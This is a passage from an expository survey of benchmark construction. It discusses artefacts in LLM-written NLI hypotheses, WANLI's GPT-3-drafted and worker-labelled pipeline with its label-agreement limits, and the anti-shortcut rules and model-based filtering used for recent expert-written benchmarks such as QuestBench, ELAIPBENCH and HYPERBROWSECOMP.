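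The similarity was so strong that a classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on SNLI's own. Some cues came from the instructions, as they did with human writers. "There" was a sign of entailment in GPT-4's hypotheses, and "couch" was a sign of contradiction in Mistral's. Both words appear in the prompt.

A likely reason for the higher scores is that GPT-4 wrote every hypothesis in its set, while SNLI's came from many workers with different habits. If GPT-4 handled each caption separately, it also had no record of having already used the pool thousands of times. Crowd workers who paste a chatbot's answers would bring the same patterns into a supposedly human dataset.

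These three models are now obsolete, and a builder can reduce repetition by varying the prompt or showing a model its earlier sentences. The 96% therefore applies only to GPT-4 with one fixed set of instructions. Anyone who uses a current model can easily repeat the check, which needs only the hypotheses and a small classifier.

In the more recent BenchMarker audit, student exam questions had fewer writing errors than crowd-written or automatically produced ones, but they also covered different subjects, so the type of writer may not be the only cause.

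### Models draft and workers label

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, divided the work differently. They used GPT-3 to write NLI pairs and Mechanical Turk workers to judge them:

1. They trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI and selected the quarter of items on which its confidence in the right label varied most during training.
2. For each of these items, they found four others with the same label that RoBERTa represented in a similar way.
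3. They showed GPT-3 the five items and had it write new ones with the same pattern.
4. They removed obvious failures, such as copies, and kept the half of the new items on which RoBERTa was most undecided.
5. Two workers labelled each remaining item. They could also edit it or discard it.

One group of examples included a premise about a 5% chance that a part is free of defects and a hypothesis about a 95% chance of a defect. From this group, GPT-3 produced a pair with the same reasoning on a new topic: "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

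To measure how undecided RoBERTa was about a new item *x*, Liu and colleagues used copies of the model saved after each pass through the training data:

σ(x) = the largest value, over the three labels *y*, of the standard deviation of pₑ(y | x) across passes *e*

Here pₑ(y | x) is the probability that the copy from pass *e* gives to label *y*. If the probability of entailment is 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 after three passes, its standard deviation is about 0.24. If the probability stays at 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.

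Workers reviewed 118,724 items, and 107,885 remained in the final dataset. Workers edited only 3.5% of these. Liu and colleagues wanted few edits because they feared that giving workers too much freedom would bring back the crowd's artefacts.

Workers often disagreed with the intended label of GPT-3's drafts. Liu and colleagues had kept equal numbers of drafts for each intended label, but only 15% of the final items are contradictions. Workers must therefore have relabelled or discarded more than half of the drafts meant as contradictions. This may help against artefacts, because a draft containing a phrase GPT-3 uses for contradictions will not always keep that label.

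RoBERTa did better on eight outside tests after training on WANLI than after training on MultiNLI, which is four times as large. The gain was 11% on HANS, a test that penalises reliance on word overlap, and 9% on Adversarial NLI. Liu and colleagues also report that WANLI has fewer of the known artefacts than MultiNLI. But these comparisons do not separate the benefit of GPT-3's drafts from the benefit of choosing items on which RoBERTa was undecided.

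WANLI's labels are a weakness if researchers use it as a test. Two workers labelled each unedited item, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Given how common each label is, they agreed on about 76% of items. For the other 24%, Liu and colleagues picked one of the two workers' labels at random. If one of the two workers was right each time, about half of these random choices are wrong, or 12% of the labels, though some of these items probably have no single right answer.

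### Instructions for expert writers in 2025 and 2026

Many recent benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, rely on experts because crowd workers can no longer write questions that are hard enough. The instructions given to these experts repeat several rules from earlier crowdsourcing projects.

*Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes QuestBench, a set of 256 questions that require searching the web. The writers were 85 students at Peking University with advanced training in fields such as law and history. Each question had to pass three tests against shortcuts:

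- No web page already gives the answer by the same chain of reasoning.
- No single detail, such as a book's ISBN, identifies the answer.
- A solver cannot skip the intermediate steps by searching for the first and last clues together.

Like the ban on word association, the ban on identifying details stops one part of the question from giving away the answer. The test for skipped steps is a partial-input test done by hand. Reviewers had to try at least three different searches before approving a question, which is more demanding than asking a validator whether a shortcut seems to exist.

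The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 57.6% of the questions it attempted. It is unclear whether the rules contributed to this result, because all the students followed them and the organisers also removed questions that a baseline model could answer. Measuring the rules' effect would require questions from students who had not received them.

For *ELAIPBENCH*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers and graduate students to write 403 multiple-choice questions about research papers. The writers had to avoid questions that could be answered by matching keywords, a problem that SQuAD's writers had created by reusing the passage's words. Wrong options had to contain misleading phrasing or partial truths.

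These instructions were not enough by themselves. An automatic check initially rejected 67% of the questions because at least one of three small models answered them correctly, and the writers had to revise them. In the next check, another expert tried to answer each question from the excerpts the writer had supplied as evidence, and 38% of questions failed the first time. These figures measure how often experts needed a second try, but not how often they would have failed without the instructions.

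Dai and colleagues also paid writers 30 yuan per question, plus a bonus of up to 60 yuan if a final expert answered incorrectly. They classified such questions as "hard", so the reported human score of 0% on the 209 hard questions is true by definition. It is more surprising that none of the 21 model set-ups got more than two of these questions right, because random guessing would get at least 10%, or about 21.

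Scores so far below chance suggest that the wrong options misled people and models in the same way, or that many official answers are wrong. The evidence check makes the second explanation less likely, because an expert had already reached each official answer from the excerpts. But the writer supplied those excerpts and could have left out a passage that supports a different answer. Independent experts would have to review the hard questions to settle this.

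*HYPERBROWSECOMP* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how well its writers avoided shortcuts. Native or highly proficient speakers of 13 languages wrote 500 questions meant to require a difficult web search. The writers had to attend a presentation, write sample questions and receive feedback before they could continue. The organisers chose the best writers as validators and offered major contributors co-authorship.

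Validators could ask for an extra detail to rule out other answers, such as the exact number of cat illustrations in a book. Such a detail confirms that a solver has found the right book but is useless as a search term. This avoids a common problem with constraints, where a clue added to make the answer unique also makes it easy to find.

Aji and colleagues then gave the questions to seven models without web access. Of the 500 questions, 121 (24%) were answered correctly by at least one model, even though trained writers had tried to make them hard and validators had checked them. Some of these answers may have come from knowledge or lucky guesses rather than cues in the wording. The organisers removed the 54 questions that two or more models had answered correctly, and another 23 that only one model had answered correctly and that seemed too specific to guess.

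The remaining 423 questions are also hard for people. Native speakers with web access but no AI help correctly answered 15 of a sample of 30, spending an average of 90 minutes on each question. Having three people answer every question, as WinoGrande did, would take about 1,900 hours at that speed.
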